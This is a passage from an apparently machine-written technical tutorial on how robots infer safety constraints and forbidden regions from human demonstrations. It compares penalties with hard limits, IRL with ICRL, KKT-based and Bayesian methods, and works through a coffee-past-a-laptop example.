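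The correct multiplier doesn't guarantee that the robot meets an average budget. When the budget is 0.5, the multiplier is 0.5, and A and B both have a penalised cost of 1.4. A planner that minimises only the penalised cost may take A every time and exceed the budget, because the coin toss has the same penalised cost. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) shows the same failure in a two-state problem where the best policy has to randomise.

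*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which no fixed set of weights guarantees a policy that meets the requirements. An agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and otherwise stay in a third region that connects them. The paper's method keeps adjusting the weights while the agent is running, so that the weight on a neglected region grows until the agent goes there.

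### The same weights in a different room

Now suppose someone rearranges the furniture so that both detours become longer, with route B at 1.7 and route C at 2.2. Route A and all the closeness values stay the same. The totals below use a weight of 1 on each feature, which is the same trade-off as (0.707, 0.707).

| Route | Closeness | Length, old room | Total, old room | Length, new room | Total, new room |
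|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| B | 0.2 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| C | 0 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 2.2 |

Route B scores better in the old room and route A scores better in the new one, so in the new room the robot carries the coffee close to the laptop, even though its weights have not changed. A hard limit of 0.2 on closeness would still exclude A, and the robot would take B.

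When the search for λ is repeated in the new room, the robot still prefers A at λ = 0.6, so λ rises to 1.2, where B has the lower total (1.94 against 1.96). The limit is the same in both rooms, but the weight needed to enforce it has doubled. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues note more generally that suitable penalty weights depend on how the environment responds to the agent's actions. A heavier weight would still fail in some rooms. With w = 2 the robot takes B in both of these rooms, but it would switch to A in any room where B is more than 1.2 longer.

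Whether A is a mistake depends on the person. Someone who weighs length and closeness equally would take A in the new room and might find a robot that insisted on B fussy. A hard limit can also leave the robot with no permitted route. If boxes block B and C, a robot with a penalty delivers the coffee past the laptop, while a robot with a limit stops. For a safety rule, stopping is usually better, since the person can move a box.

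The robot cannot tell from the demonstration in the old room which kind of person it is dealing with. If the person chose perfectly, taking B fits any weight from 0.5 to 2.5 and any limit from 0.2 up to just under 0.8. If the person took B again in the new room, the combined odds for "A is forbidden" over "equal weights" would rise to about 4 to 1, although a weight of 2 would still explain both choices well. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) choose the settings for new demonstrations with this ambiguity in mind, because a learned reward transfers reliably only if the demonstrations come from sufficiently different dynamics.

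### Does the robot need a separate model of the constraint?

If a multiplier can turn a limit into a penalty, ordinary IRL might be enough to learn safety limits. Researchers disagree about this. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL) usually takes the reward r as known and infers the safety cost g with three nested searches:

max over g, max over λ, min over π of [J(π_E, r − λg) − J(π, r − λg)].

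J(π, f) is the expected total of f under policy π, and π_E is the demonstrator's policy. The innermost search finds the policy that does best compared with the demonstrator's under the current penalty. The outer two searches are for the safety cost and multiplier under which the demonstrator does best relative to that policy.

Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth (2024), in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that λ and g appear only as a product. If the robot may learn any scaled version of g, it can absorb λ into g and drop the middle search, which leaves an ordinary IRL problem. They prove that the two problems have the same optimal value when the allowed safety costs form a convex cone, which includes every non-negative multiple of each allowed function. A network that outputs only values between 0 and 1, as in some earlier methods, doesn't meet this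 condition.

*Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that Lagrangian methods are sensitive to the multiplier's starting value and to the learning rate, which is a practical reason to want the simpler search. Hugessen and colleagues compared their method with MECL, a standard Lagrangian method, on that benchmark's five simulated bodies, including an ant, a swimmer and a half-cheetah (a two-legged runner). Most of the constraints blocked part of the x-axis. They averaged the results over five random seeds.

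Plain IRL broke the constraints less often than MECL on most summary statistics and earned similar or higher rewards before the first violation. An improved version earned clearly more reward than MECL on all four statistics and had fewer violations on three. Most of the gain over plain IRL came from a term that pushes the learned safety cost towards zero on the demonstrator's own trajectories.

These results show that IRL can compete with ICRL, but not that it is better. The two methods used different policy-training algorithms, and MECL performed poorly when Hugessen and colleagues tried to rebuild it with their own. Results also varied a lot between seeds. Every test took place in the same environment as the learning, so none of them resembles the move to the new room.

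*Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies this simplification, which it calls inverse reward correction (IRC). IRC learns a term Δr that makes the demonstrator's policy optimal for the reward r + Δr, then uses Δr as a fixed penalty.

IRC needs less data than ICRL. Yue and colleagues prove upper bounds on the number of samples for each method, and the bound for ICRL is larger by a factor of 1/(1 − γ)², ignoring other terms. This factor is about 11 at the discount factor γ = 0.7 used in their grid experiments, and 10,000 at 0.99. ICRL needs the extra samples to work out which actions would have earned more than the demonstrator's, the same clue that Chou and colleagues use. The proofs assume a finite number of states and actions, and a learner that can query what any action would lead to in any state and what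 the expert would do there. A person guiding a robot arm a few times provides much less information. The factor also compares two worst-case guarantees, so it doesn't predict how much longer training would take.

The drawback to these savings is that a correction that works in one environment can fail when the environment changes. In a worked example from Yue and colleagues, an agent crosses a grid of ten cells to reach a reward of 10, and the direct path runs through a forbidden cell. A correction of −3 on that cell makes the agent go around, because the detour is then worth 2.40 and the direct path only 1.90. Yue and colleagues then raise the reward to 20 and make movement unreliable in four cells. The direct path is now worth 6.80 and the detour 4.05, so the agent walks through the forbidden cell. This is the same problem as in the changed room, except that here the reward increases as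 well as the detour getting worse.

For hard constraints, the safety cost learned by ICRL provably blocks every action that would have broken the rule to the person's advantage in both settings, assuming the estimation error is small. The guarantee doesn't cover the laptop in a far corner, where breaking the rule would have gained the person nothing.

Experiments on four grids of 49 cells agreed with the theory. Movement was twice as random in each new setting, and the reward at the goal rose from 1 to between 2 and 15. IRC learned faster in the original grids but produced unsafe policies in the new ones. The ICRL policies ended up safe and earned about as much as the expert. A test with the half-cheetah, where rewards rose by only 10% and the sensors became noisy, also favoured ICRL, though it used only three random seeds.

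The advantage shrinks when the budget is above zero. In one grid with a budget of 0.015, IRC stayed safe as the goal reward rose from 1 to 1.4 and became unsafe at 1.6, while ICRL was safe up to 2, the largest value tested. But a change in how the agent moves can make ICRL unsafe too. Yue and colleagues give an example where the true safety cost of a cell is 1, the learned cost is 0.85 and the budget is 0.8, ignoring a discount that applies to all three. Both costs exceed the budget, so the cell is off limits at first. If the move into the cell then succeeds only 90% of the time, the true expected cost drops to 0.9, still over budget, but the learned one drops to 0.765, which is under budget.

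The two papers conflict less than they seem to. Hugessen and colleagues say that a robot should reuse the learned function as a constraint in a new task and find a new multiplier for it, whereas Yue and colleagues tested what happens when the penalty stays fixed. In the laptop example, suppose IRL in the old room learns a penalty of 0.6 · closeness. If the robot keeps this penalty fixed in the new room, it takes route A. The demonstrated route scored 0.12 on the penalty. If the robot instead treats 0.12 as a limit, it excludes A, which scores 0.48, and picks B. It therefore seems reasonable to learn the constraint with ordinary IRL and apply it as a limit, but neither paper tests that combination in a changed environment. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also argues for modelling safety explicitly, on the grounds that learned rewards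 then transfer more efficiently to new tasks.

Even a hard limit may not transfer to a robot that moves differently. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) shows that constraint learning recovers the states from which failure is inevitable, rather than the states where failure has already happened. For a fast, heavy arm, these include states where it is still well short of the laptop but can no longer stop in time. A lighter arm that used the same limit would stay farther away than necessary, and a heavier one would come too close.

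### Matching the form to the wish

A few demonstrations rarely reveal whether a person has a penalty or a hard limit in mind, so a designer usually has to choose one for each feature before inference starts.

A forbidden set is a good way to model contact with a hot pan, because a single touch can melt a cable or burn a sleeve, and no saving in time makes up for that. The set should also include states in which the arm is moving towards the pan too fast to stop. Sensors and motors are noisy, so a robot can rarely make the probability of contact exactly zero. In practice, the constraint is a very small upper limit on the probability of ever touching the pan.

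Personal distance is mostly a matter of degree. People let a robot pass closer in a narrow kitchen than in an empty hall. A penalty allows for this because the detour in the kitchen is much longer, whereas a fixed limit of one metre could leave the robot stuck at the door. Liu and colleagues describe a similar case on the highway, where the acceptable gap between merging cars shrinks in slow, dense traffic and grows in bad weather. Bumping into someone is not a matter of degree, so it is probably sensible to combine a penalty on closeness with a hard limit a short distance from the body.

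Speed near a person calls for a limit at every instant, and the limit has to depend on distance:

speed_t ≤ v_max(distance_t) at every time t.

Under a penalty, the robot could rush past someone whenever that saved enough time. A limit on average speed fails too, because a robot that moves at 0.1 metres per second for nine instants and 1.6 for one averages only 0.25. The closest match in Wachi and colleagues' survey is a constraint that must hold at every step, with a threshold that changes over time. Their example is a speed limit that changes during a drive. If the robot's state includes its speed and its distance from the person, the same rule can be written as a forbidden set of speed and distance pairs.

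An accumulated bound is appropriate when the total matters. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of an electric car that must not use more energy than its battery holds before it reaches a charger. In a home, someone might tolerate a cleaning robot around their desk for ten minutes a day but not for an hour. A CMDP would limit the robot to ten minutes only on average, so if the person means ten minutes every day, the limit has to apply to each day separately.

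## Inferring forbidden regions from the routes people do not take

A designer who wants a hard limit around the laptop must still work out where it lies. The main evidence is a better route that the person could have taken but didn't. Scobee and Sastry use this evidence by assuming that the person's cost function is known and calculating which constraint would make the demonstrations most probable.

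### The constraint that removes the most probability

With a forbidden set F, the Boltzmann model gives any trajectory that stays out of F the probability

P(trajectory | F) = exp(−β · cost) / Z(F),

where Z(F) leaves out every trajectory that enters F. For N independent demonstrations, the total probability is the product of the N numerators divided by Z(F) to the power N. The numerators don't depend on F as long as no demonstration enters it, so the best F is the one that makes Z(F) smallest.

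Let p(F) be the total probability, with no constraint in force, of all the trajectories that enter F. Forbidding F shrinks Z by a factor of 1 − p(F), which multiplies the probability of the demonstrations by

1 / (1 − p(F))ᴺ.

The robot therefore chooses the candidate with the largest p(F) among those that no demonstration enters. If all candidates have the same prior probability, the chosen one is also the most probable constraint given the demonstrations.

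In the three-route example, suppose the robot knows that only length matters, so without constraints the person would take A, B and C with probabilities of about 0.81, 0.18 and 0.01. The person takes B. Forbidding the region that only A crosses raises B's probability from 0.18 to 0.92, while forbidding C's region raises it only to 0.182. Avoiding C is weak evidence of a constraint because the person was unlikely to take C anyway. After three demonstrations of B, forbidding A makes the data about 136 times more probable, while forbidding C makes them only 1.05 times more probable.

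Each of Scobee and Sastry's candidate constraints bans a single state, a single action or every non-zero value of a single feature. Route B has a closeness to the laptop of 0.2, so the algorithm cannot ban closeness without ruling out the demonstration. It could ban the individual places along route A, but that rule would be useless once someone moved the laptop. For a rule that follows the laptop, the designer would have to add a yes/no feature for being very close to it.

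Scobee and Sastry modify an algorithm by Ziebart and colleagues to find p(F) for each candidate without listing every trajectory. Their version computes the share of trajectories that meet a feature at least once, whereas the original computes the average number of times a trajectory meets it. A trajectory in which the cup spends five instants beside the laptop therefore counts once instead of five times.

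### When to stop adding constraints

One constraint rarely explains all the demonstrations, and the number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the number of candidate constraints. Scobee and Sastry use a greedy algorithm that repeatedly adds the best single constraint and recomputes the probabilities. After i rounds, its constraints remove at least 1 − ((i − 1)/i)ⁱ of the probability that the best set of i constraints would remove. This minimum is 75% for two constraints and never falls below about 63%.

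The algorithm also needs a stopping rule. If it can forbid anything, the demonstrations are most probable when it forbids everything the person didn't do. In the example, forbidding both A and C gives B a probability of 1, but the robot can then only repeat B. Scobee and Sastry avoid this by stopping when the next constraint would improve the fit by less than a threshold. They measure fit with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the demonstrations. If every demonstration takes B, the divergence is −ln P(B).

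| Forbidden so far | Probability of B | KL divergence | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.18 | 1.72 | |
| A | 0.92 | 0.08 | 1.64 |
| A and C | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.08 |

With the threshold of 0.1 that Scobee and Sastry chose, the algorithm forbids A and stops. With a threshold of 0.05, it would also forbid C.

The divergence depends on the share of demonstrations that take each route, not on the number of demonstrations, so one demonstration of B produces the same table as a hundred. With few demonstrations, the algorithm can therefore forbid routes that are allowed. Suppose that nothing is off limits and that the robot knows the person weighs length and closeness equally. The person then takes A and C about 20% of the time each. After one demonstration of B, forbidding A would improve the fit by 0.23 and then forbidding C would improve it by another 0.30, so the algorithm would wrongly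 forbid both. More demonstrations correct this because the algorithm cannot forbid a route the person has taken, but even ten demonstrations have about a one-in-ten chance of not including A.

### Tests on a grid and with people walking

Scobee and Sastry tested the algorithm on a 9-by-9 grid in which an agent travels from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right, preferring short paths. They hid constraints on states, actions and two extra features, then sampled 100 demonstrations from an agent that obeyed them. The algorithm found constraints of all three kinds and selected no false ones in that run. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left because an agent heading right would almost never make that move anyway, so its absence from the demonstrations was not evidence of a ban.

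False positives were more common at low thresholds and less common with more demonstrations. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the selected constraints fit the demonstrations very well, but many were false. A good fit to a few demonstrations is therefore poor evidence that the constraints are right.

They also used recordings of 16 volunteers walking across a room with an obstacle on the floor. They divided the floor into one-foot squares. They learned a reward from recordings of people crossing the same space without the obstacle, rather than assuming that the walkers minimised distance in a particular way, and then looked for constraints that would explain the change in routes. The algorithm detected the central obstacle but also marked three empty squares.

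It didn't mark every square of the obstacle either. The squares it did mark already made the person unlikely to cross the others on that walk, so marking those too would hardly have improved the fit. A robot crossing the room from another direction might still drive into one of the unmarked squares. Lowering the threshold would mark more of the obstacle, but could also wrongly mark more squares elsewhere.

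### Sampling the cheaper trajectories

Chou and colleagues use the same clue without probabilities. They treat a trajectory as unsafe if the robot could carry it out and it scores better than the demonstration on the task's objective. An arm has too many of these trajectories to list, so they sample them with a method called hit-and-run, which treats a whole trajectory as one point in a high-dimensional space. Starting from the demonstration, the sampler picks a random direction, finds how far it can go before the trajectory stops being feasible or scoring better, and jumps to a random point along that stretch. With enough repetitions, the samples spread evenly over the trajectories treated as unsafe.

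The next step divides the space into cells and uses an integer program to label each cell 0 for safe or 1 for unsafe. Every cell that a demonstration passes through must be 0, and every more efficient trajectory must pass through at least one cell labeled 1. In a 5-by-5 grid with a U-shaped obstacle, there are about 34 million ways to label the cells. Four demonstrations leave 256 possible labelings, and adding the more efficient trajectories leaves 3. These three differ only in two cells, and no further demonstration could separate them because every more efficient trajectory crosses both cells or neither.

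A long shortcut is weak evidence of which points are unsafe, because the violation could be anywhere along it. Chou and colleagues therefore also sample replacements for short segments of the demonstration, keeping the rest fixed. If moving a single point improves the trajectory on the demonstrator's objective, that point's new position must be unsafe.

The same reasoning limits what the robot can learn for certain. It can conclude that a state is unsafe only if it knows that every other state on the trajectory is safe, so the unsafe state must be within one time step of a safe one. Chou and colleagues prove that the robot can be certain only about an outer shell of the forbidden region, one step thick. This limit matters little if the robot learns the whole shell, because the arm would have to land in the shell to reach the interior, but the robot usually learns only part of it. If the cost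 is path length, for instance, no path is shorter than a straight line, so a person who walks straight along a wall provides no evidence that the wall is there.

People don't choose perfectly, so the method allows a demonstration to have up to 1 + δ times the cost of the best safe trajectory. It counts a trajectory as certainly unsafe only if its cost is less than the demonstration's cost divided by 1 + δ. Route A is 1.0 long and B is 1.3, so A counts as unsafe only if δ is below 0.3. If δ is 0.3 or more, the person might have taken B through carelessness even though A was safe.

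Chou and colleagues tested a version of this with people steering a simulated car around a box and between trees. They treated any trajectory that was at least 10% better than the person's on the task objective as certainly unsafe, and gave those with a smaller advantage a lower probability of being unsafe. The learned region had the largest error of all their experiments. In another test, a vehicle had to avoid slopes steep enough to make it slip. A single computer-generated path over hilly ground was enough to recover the slope limit exactly, because the rule was already known to concern slope and the robot only had to find the cut-off.

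Grids become impractical as dimensions are added. In *Learning Parametric Constraints in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2019) instead assume a shape for the region, such as a box, and solve for its edges. In one test, similar to the coffee example, a seven-joint arm brings someone a cup while keeping it level and staying a certain distance away, which amounts to upper and lower limits on three position coordinates and three angles. The learned safe region matched the true one exactly with seven computer-generated demonstrations, and closely with five that a person gave in virtual reality.

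A robot can infer the wrong forbidden region if it describes the region with too simple a shape. In one example, a U-shaped obstacle takes three boxes to describe, but two boxes were enough to explain the first two demonstrations. Those two boxes also covered some safe ground. The third demonstration contradicted the two-box description, so the algorithm added another box, which removed the error. The robot cannot detect that its description is too simple until a demonstration contradicts it.

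### Finding the limit from a bend in the path

A rubber band stretched around a post is straight except where it touches the post, so its bends show where the post is. Similarly, a robot can use optimality conditions to infer forbidden regions from a demonstration.

Suppose the cup travels from a point 40 cm to the left of the laptop's centre to a point 40 cm to the right. The person steers it in two straight lines through a midpoint h centimetres in front of the centre, so the path length is 2√(40² + h²). If the person chooses h = 30, the length is 100 cm, and each centimetre closer to the laptop would save about 1.2 cm. Someone who cared only about length would have taken that saving, so a limit must have stopped them. If the limit is a minimum distance d, the choice of h has to satisfy four conditions:

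- 1.2 − λ = 0
- λ ≥ 0
- d − h ≤ 0
- λ · (d − h) = 0.

These are the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, and λ is the Lagrange multiplier from the discussion of penalties. The first condition gives λ = 1.2. Because λ isn't zero, the last condition requires d to equal h, so the limit is exactly 30 cm. If the person had gone straight through the middle, there would have been no saving to explain, so λ would be zero and the robot would learn only that the path was allowed.

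A real trajectory has conditions like these for every instant and every coordinate, plus terms for how the robot moves. *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty* solves them together to find the edges of the forbidden region, and tests the method on a seven-joint arm and a quadrotor. If the demonstrator was slightly off the best path, the method looks for the region that comes closest to meeting the conditions. It can solve for unknown weights in the cost at the same time.

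A method based on KKT conditions compares the demonstration only with small changes to it. Suppose someone carries the cup round the far side of the laptop out of habit, although the near side is shorter and safe. A method that assumes people take the best possible route would forbid the near side, whereas the KKT method would learn from how tightly the path bends around the laptop and infer nothing about the near side. This makes it better suited to people, who often settle on a reasonable route and make small improvements to it without comparing every alternative.

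### Generating the alternatives from a learned model

CF-KKT (counterfactual KKT), which Zhang and colleagues published in October 2026, combines KKT conditions with a model of the robot's motion learned from the safe demonstrations. It also trains a neural network to score how far inside or outside the forbidden region each state is.

This scoring network learns partly from the demonstrations, through approximate KKT conditions applied to one time step at a time. It also learns from counterfactuals, which are alternatives that the demonstrator did not take. CF-KKT creates them in four steps:

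1. Take a stretch of 24 time steps from a demonstration and make 64 copies of its actions, each with random changes.
2. Use the learned model to predict where each copy would lead, and do the same for the original actions.
3. Add up the predicted reward over the stretch, plus an estimate of the reward still to come from the final state. Without this estimate, a shortcut into a dead end could look like an improvement.
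4. Keep the copies that score higher than the original, and train the scoring network to mark them as forbidden.

Zhang and colleagues prove that a higher-scoring copy must break the constraint at some point if the demonstrator was optimal and both the motion model and the reward estimate are exact. These conditions don't hold exactly in practice, so they checked the copies against the true constraints in five simulated locomotion tasks. In each task, at least 92% of the copies that CF-KKT kept violated the true constraint. The length of the stretch mattered for some constraints. In a task that limits how far back a half-cheetah may run, no copy had crossed the limit after one step, but 83% were beyond it by the last.

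The main comparison was with ICSDICE, an earlier method that also learns constraints from a fixed dataset. Both methods had 50,000 recorded steps of safe behaviour, and ICSDICE had another 200,000 that could include violations. Zhang and colleagues then trained a policy under each learned constraint and counted how many steps in every 1,000 broke the true constraint.

| Simulated body | What the hidden constraint limits | ICSDICE | CF-KKT |
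|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | Forward speed | 87.5 | 2.8 |
| Ant | Joint speeds | 82.3 | 15.3 |
| Hopper | Foot angle | 110.6 | 17.6 |
| Half-cheetah | Position | 83.0 | 54.3 |
| Walker | Forward speed | 170.1 | 74.3 |

CF-KKT had fewer violations in every task and earned more reward in two of them, the ant with limited joint speeds and the hopper. In four simulated mazes, where the learned region can be drawn, its overlap with the true region averaged 71% of their combined area, compared with 43% for ICSDICE. These are large improvements, but the walker still broke its speed limit 7% of the time, which is not safe. The tests also involved no physical robots or human demonstrators.

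When Zhang and colleagues trained the network on counterfactuals alone, it classified every step in the data they used to check it as forbidden, in all five tasks. Scobee and Sastry's threshold prevents this same useless result. When they trained the network on the KKT conditions alone, it allowed too much in four of the five tasks. It seems that the network learns from the counterfactuals which behaviour might be forbidden, and that the demonstrations keep it from classifying everything as forbidden.

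### Wrong costs and single lapses

Most of these methods take the cost as known. Chou and colleagues do so deliberately, because if a constraint is treated as just another penalty, the robot can't tell whether the person was avoiding the penalty or pursuing the task. Fixing the cost in advance removes this ambiguity, but the robot can infer the wrong constraint if that cost is wrong. In the midpoint example, a person with no limit who thinks each extra centimetre of distance is worth 1.2 cm of path would also choose h = 30. A robot whose cost counts only path length would infer a hard limit of 30 cm and might not pass through a 29 cm gap that the person would be willing to use.

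The opposite mistake is more dangerous. Suppose the person cares only about length but has a strict rule against route A. If the robot wrongly models them as weighing length and closeness equally, it already gives B a 59% probability. Adding a ban on A to the model raises that only to 74%, so seeing the person choose B is much weaker evidence for the real rule than it should be.

Recording people without the obstacle, as in the walking test, is a sensible way to estimate the cost function accurately. For the coffee task, someone could do a few runs with the laptop off the table. This doesn't work for a hazard that nobody can remove, such as a built-in stove. If the robot doesn't know the goal of the task either, it has to infer the goal and the rule together.

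Learning the reward from data creates another problem, because KKT conditions depend on how the reward changes from one state to the next. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the true reward with a network trained to predict its value, violations in the half-cheetah task rose from 54 to 134 steps per 1,000. Training the network to match the true reward's slopes as well brought them down to 51. For the ant with limited joint speeds, the same change reduced violations only from 89 to 67, compared with 15 under the true reward. Training on the slopes also requires knowing the true reward, so a robot that lacks it can't use this method.

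Mistakes by the person can do more damage than a slightly wrong cost. Suppose someone takes route B nineteen times and then, while distracted, takes A once. Scobee and Sastry's rule excludes any constraint that would make a demonstration impossible, so the algorithm has to allow A whatever the other nineteen demonstrations show. A method that inferred a penalty instead would still give A a large weight, because the Boltzmann model allows for occasional errors and the other nineteen demonstrations support that weight. Scobee and Sastry acknowledge the problem and suggest relaxing the requirement in future work.

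The 2019 box-fitting method has a partial safeguard. When the data conflict, it can discard some of the more efficient trajectories it had labeled unsafe, but it still treats every demonstrated state as safe. Until methods can allow for errors in the demonstrations, it is probably worth having demonstrators review their recordings and delete any runs they regret.

### States from which failure is unavoidable

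Even with a known cost and perfect demonstrations, the learned region may not be the one the person had in mind. Suppose an arm is moving towards the laptop at 1 metre per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared. It needs 10 cm to stop, so at 8 cm away it will hit the laptop whatever it does. A careful demonstrator never enters that state, so the robot may learn that it is forbidden, even though the arm has not yet touched the laptop.

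*Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* proves that avoiding contact and avoiding every state that makes contact inevitable lead to the same best behaviour, so no number of demonstrations can distinguish the two rules. The paper also proves that an ideal learner recovers the larger set, which contains every state that makes contact inevitable and is known in control theory as the backward reachable tube. The proof assumes that the demonstrator varies their behaviour enough to visit every safe state. In practice, demonstrations of many tasks can provide much of that coverage.

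The paper tests this with two simulated cars that must avoid a round obstacle. Both roll forward at a speed of 0.6, and disturbances can push them at up to 0.6 along each axis. One car can change its speed by up to 1.5, enough to stop and reverse against the push, while the other can change it by only 0.7, too little to do so. From about 200 demonstrations for each car, the learned region stayed close to the obstacle for the agile car and was larger for the sluggish one. Both regions resembled the tubes that a standard solver computed from the true obstacle. The paper notes that earlier research mostly used agile systems, for which the tube and the obstacle nearly coincide, so the difference was easy to miss.

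A limit learned on one arm can therefore make a lighter arm too cautious or let a heavier one get too close to the obstacle. The second problem is avoidable if the limit is learned on a very agile arm. The limit is then close to the real obstacle, and the heavier arm's planner can look far enough ahead to allow for its own braking distance. The paper suggests collecting demonstrations on several robots and forbidding only the states that all the learned regions share, but it doesn't test this.

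For a robot that will keep the same body, the larger set is more useful. Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, use it to train a safety filter, a program that changes the commands of a robot's ordinary controller only when they would lead somewhere unsafe. The filter has to step in before a collision becomes inevitable, so it needs the tube. In four simulated settings, including a car and a quadrotor, their filter performed about as well as one trained with the correct safety labels. They caution that if the demonstrator strays from the ordinary controller's behaviour for reasons unrelated to safety, the forbidden region will also include the safe states the demonstrator skips.

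## Keeping and using uncertainty about where the limit lies

Most methods for finding forbidden regions return a single map in which each place is either allowed or forbidden, so the planner treats a boundary based on a hundred demonstrations the same as one based on two. This matters because errors in the two directions have different consequences. Overestimating the distance a person wants from the laptop by 3 cm makes the coffee arrive slightly later, while underestimating it by the same amount makes the robot pass closer than the person allows. A robot that keeps the whole posterior can account for this difference when planning.

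### What three passes reveal about a minimum distance

The numbers in this example are invented for illustration. A person carries a cup past a laptop three times, and the closest approaches are 22, 25 and 31 cm. The robot assumes that the person has a minimum distance, d, and never goes inside it. Before the first pass, it treats every d from 0 to 50 cm as equally likely. It also assumes that people leave some room to spare, so the closest approach x exceeds d by an exponentially distributed amount with a rate of 0.1 per cm:

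p(x | d) = 0.1 · exp(−0.1(x − d)) if x ≥ d, and 0 otherwise.

At this rate, the room to spare averages 10 cm. Multiplying the three likelihoods adds their exponents, which gives −7.8 + 0.3d. The −7.8 is the same for every d, so the posterior is proportional to exp(0.3d) up to 22 cm. Above 22 cm it is zero, because the person has been that close. The probability that the limit is more than 15 cm is

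(exp(6.6) − exp(4.5)) / (exp(6.6) − 1) ≈ 0.88.

After the 22 cm pass alone, the posterior is proportional to exp(0.1d) and the same probability is 0.57. The other two passes raise it even though they were farther from the laptop. If the limit were only 5 cm, the person would have left 17, 20 and 26 cm to spare, which is unlikely three times in a row.

A robot that passed the laptop at the posterior mean, 18.7 cm, would have a 63% chance of being too close, because most of the probability lies between 18.7 and 22 cm. The most probable value, 22 cm, is safe in this example, but only because the model assumes that people never break their own limits.

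Suppose the person is distracted on a fourth pass and comes within 5 cm. Under the strict model, the limit can't be more than 5 cm, so the probability that it exceeds 15 cm drops from 0.88 to 0. The robot can avoid this by assuming that the person has a 5% chance of being inattentive on each pass, and that an inattentive person's closest approach is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 50 cm. The probability is then 0.87 after the first three passes and 0.59 after the fourth.

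The probability also depends on how much room people usually leave. If the average were 20 cm instead of 10, the strict model would give 0.67 after three passes instead of 0.88. A designer could estimate this average by telling people the limit for an object and recording them as they pass the object.

### Sampling maps of forbidden states

Many places on a table might be off limits, so the robot needs a posterior over whole maps. *Bayesian Methods for Constraint Inference in Reinforcement Learning* (Papadimitriou, Anwar and Brown, 2022) introduced a method for this called Bayesian inverse constraint reinforcement learning (BICRL). BICRL assumes the task reward is known and samples a yes/no vector, which marks whether each state is off limits, and a penalty for entering any state that is.

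BICRL uses Markov chain Monte Carlo, the random walk that Ramachandran and Amir used for rewards:

1. Start with a guess at the vector and the penalty.
2. Propose a small change, such as flipping one entry of the vector or shifting the penalty.
3. Solve the planning problem under the proposed map to find how probable the person's actions would be.
4. Accept or reject the proposal by the same likelihood-ratio rule as in the search over weights.

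The share of samples that mark a state "yes" then approximates the probability that the state is off limits.

With only two uncertain regions, the robot can calculate the posterior exactly. For the three routes past the laptop, we assume that the person cares only about length, β is 5, and entering a forbidden region carries a penalty of 1. Only route A crosses one of the uncertain regions, and only route C crosses the other. Before the demonstration, each region has an even chance of being forbidden. After the person demonstrates B once, the posterior is as follows.

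| Forbidden regions | Probability of B | Posterior |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.18 | 0.081 |
| A's only | 0.90 | 0.403 |
| C's only | 0.18 | 0.082 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.435 |

Adding the rows gives an 84% chance that A's region is forbidden and a 52% chance that C's is. C's probability is barely above its prior of 50%, yet the most probable single map forbids both regions. A robot that kept only this map would treat both bans as equally certain. Liu and colleagues describe two summaries of BICRL's samples, the most probable map and the average. The average is more informative here because it preserves the difference between 84% and 52%.

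BICRL can learn from imperfect demonstrations because it penalizes entering a forbidden state but does not treat it as impossible. In the earlier example of nineteen passes along B and one lapse along A, Scobee and Sastry's algorithm had to allow A. Under BICRL with a penalty of 1, those twenty choices are about 650 billion times more probable if A's region is forbidden than if everything is allowed.

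However, the lapse lowers the estimated penalty. A penalty of 1 explains the twenty choices better than a penalty of 2, because with a penalty of 2 someone would almost never take A. If the robot planned with a penalty of 1, it would cross the forbidden region whenever that shortened the route by more than 1. A designer who wants a hard constraint should therefore keep the yes/no vector and discard the penalty.

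BICRL can also use partial trajectories and even separate state-action pairs. Its likelihood is a product of the probabilities of individual actions, so a gap in the recording only removes some factors. If a box hides the arm from the camera for two seconds, the robot can still learn from the motion before and after.

In tests by Papadimitriou and colleagues, BICRL recovered constraints more accurately than earlier methods, which return a single estimate, and this led to safer policies. The drawback is that BICRL has to solve a planning problem at every step of its random walk, and the walk may need many steps because a grid of 100 cells has about 10³⁰ possible maps. A hierarchical version infers constraints in smaller parts of the space and then combines the results.

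### Learning limits from ranked demonstrations

If a person says which demonstrations are better, the robot can skip the planning step. Papadimitriou and Brown (2024), in *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models*, call their version of this preference-based BICRL, or PBICRL. It works with features instead of individual states, and the weight on each feature is

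θ = known weight + c · penalty,

where c is 1 if the feature is a constraint and 0 if it isn't. The robot samples c and the penalty separately for each feature, so touching a laptop can have a different penalty from touching a napkin.

The person sorts the demonstrations into groups, such as good, bad and very bad. For a demonstration i from a better group than demonstration j, the model gives

P(i preferred to j) = exp(−βCᵢ − m) / [exp(−βCᵢ − m) + exp(−βCⱼ)],

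where C is now the average cost per time step. The denominator contains only two recorded trajectories, so the robot doesn't have to solve for a new policy or sum over everything the person could have done. Sorting is also quick for the person. Three groups of 60 demonstrations produce 10,800 comparisons between groups.

The margin m sets how far apart the two groups should be. With no margin, a cost difference of 3 (after multiplying by β) gives a probability of 0.95 that the model ranks the pair correctly, so increasing the difference further barely improves the fit. With a margin of 2.9, the same difference gives a probability of only 0.52, and the robot has to increase it to 5.9 to get back to 0.95. The person says roughly how the gaps compare, for example that "very bad" is four times as far below "bad" as "bad" is below "good", and the method tries several sets of margins and keeps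 those that reproduce this ratio.

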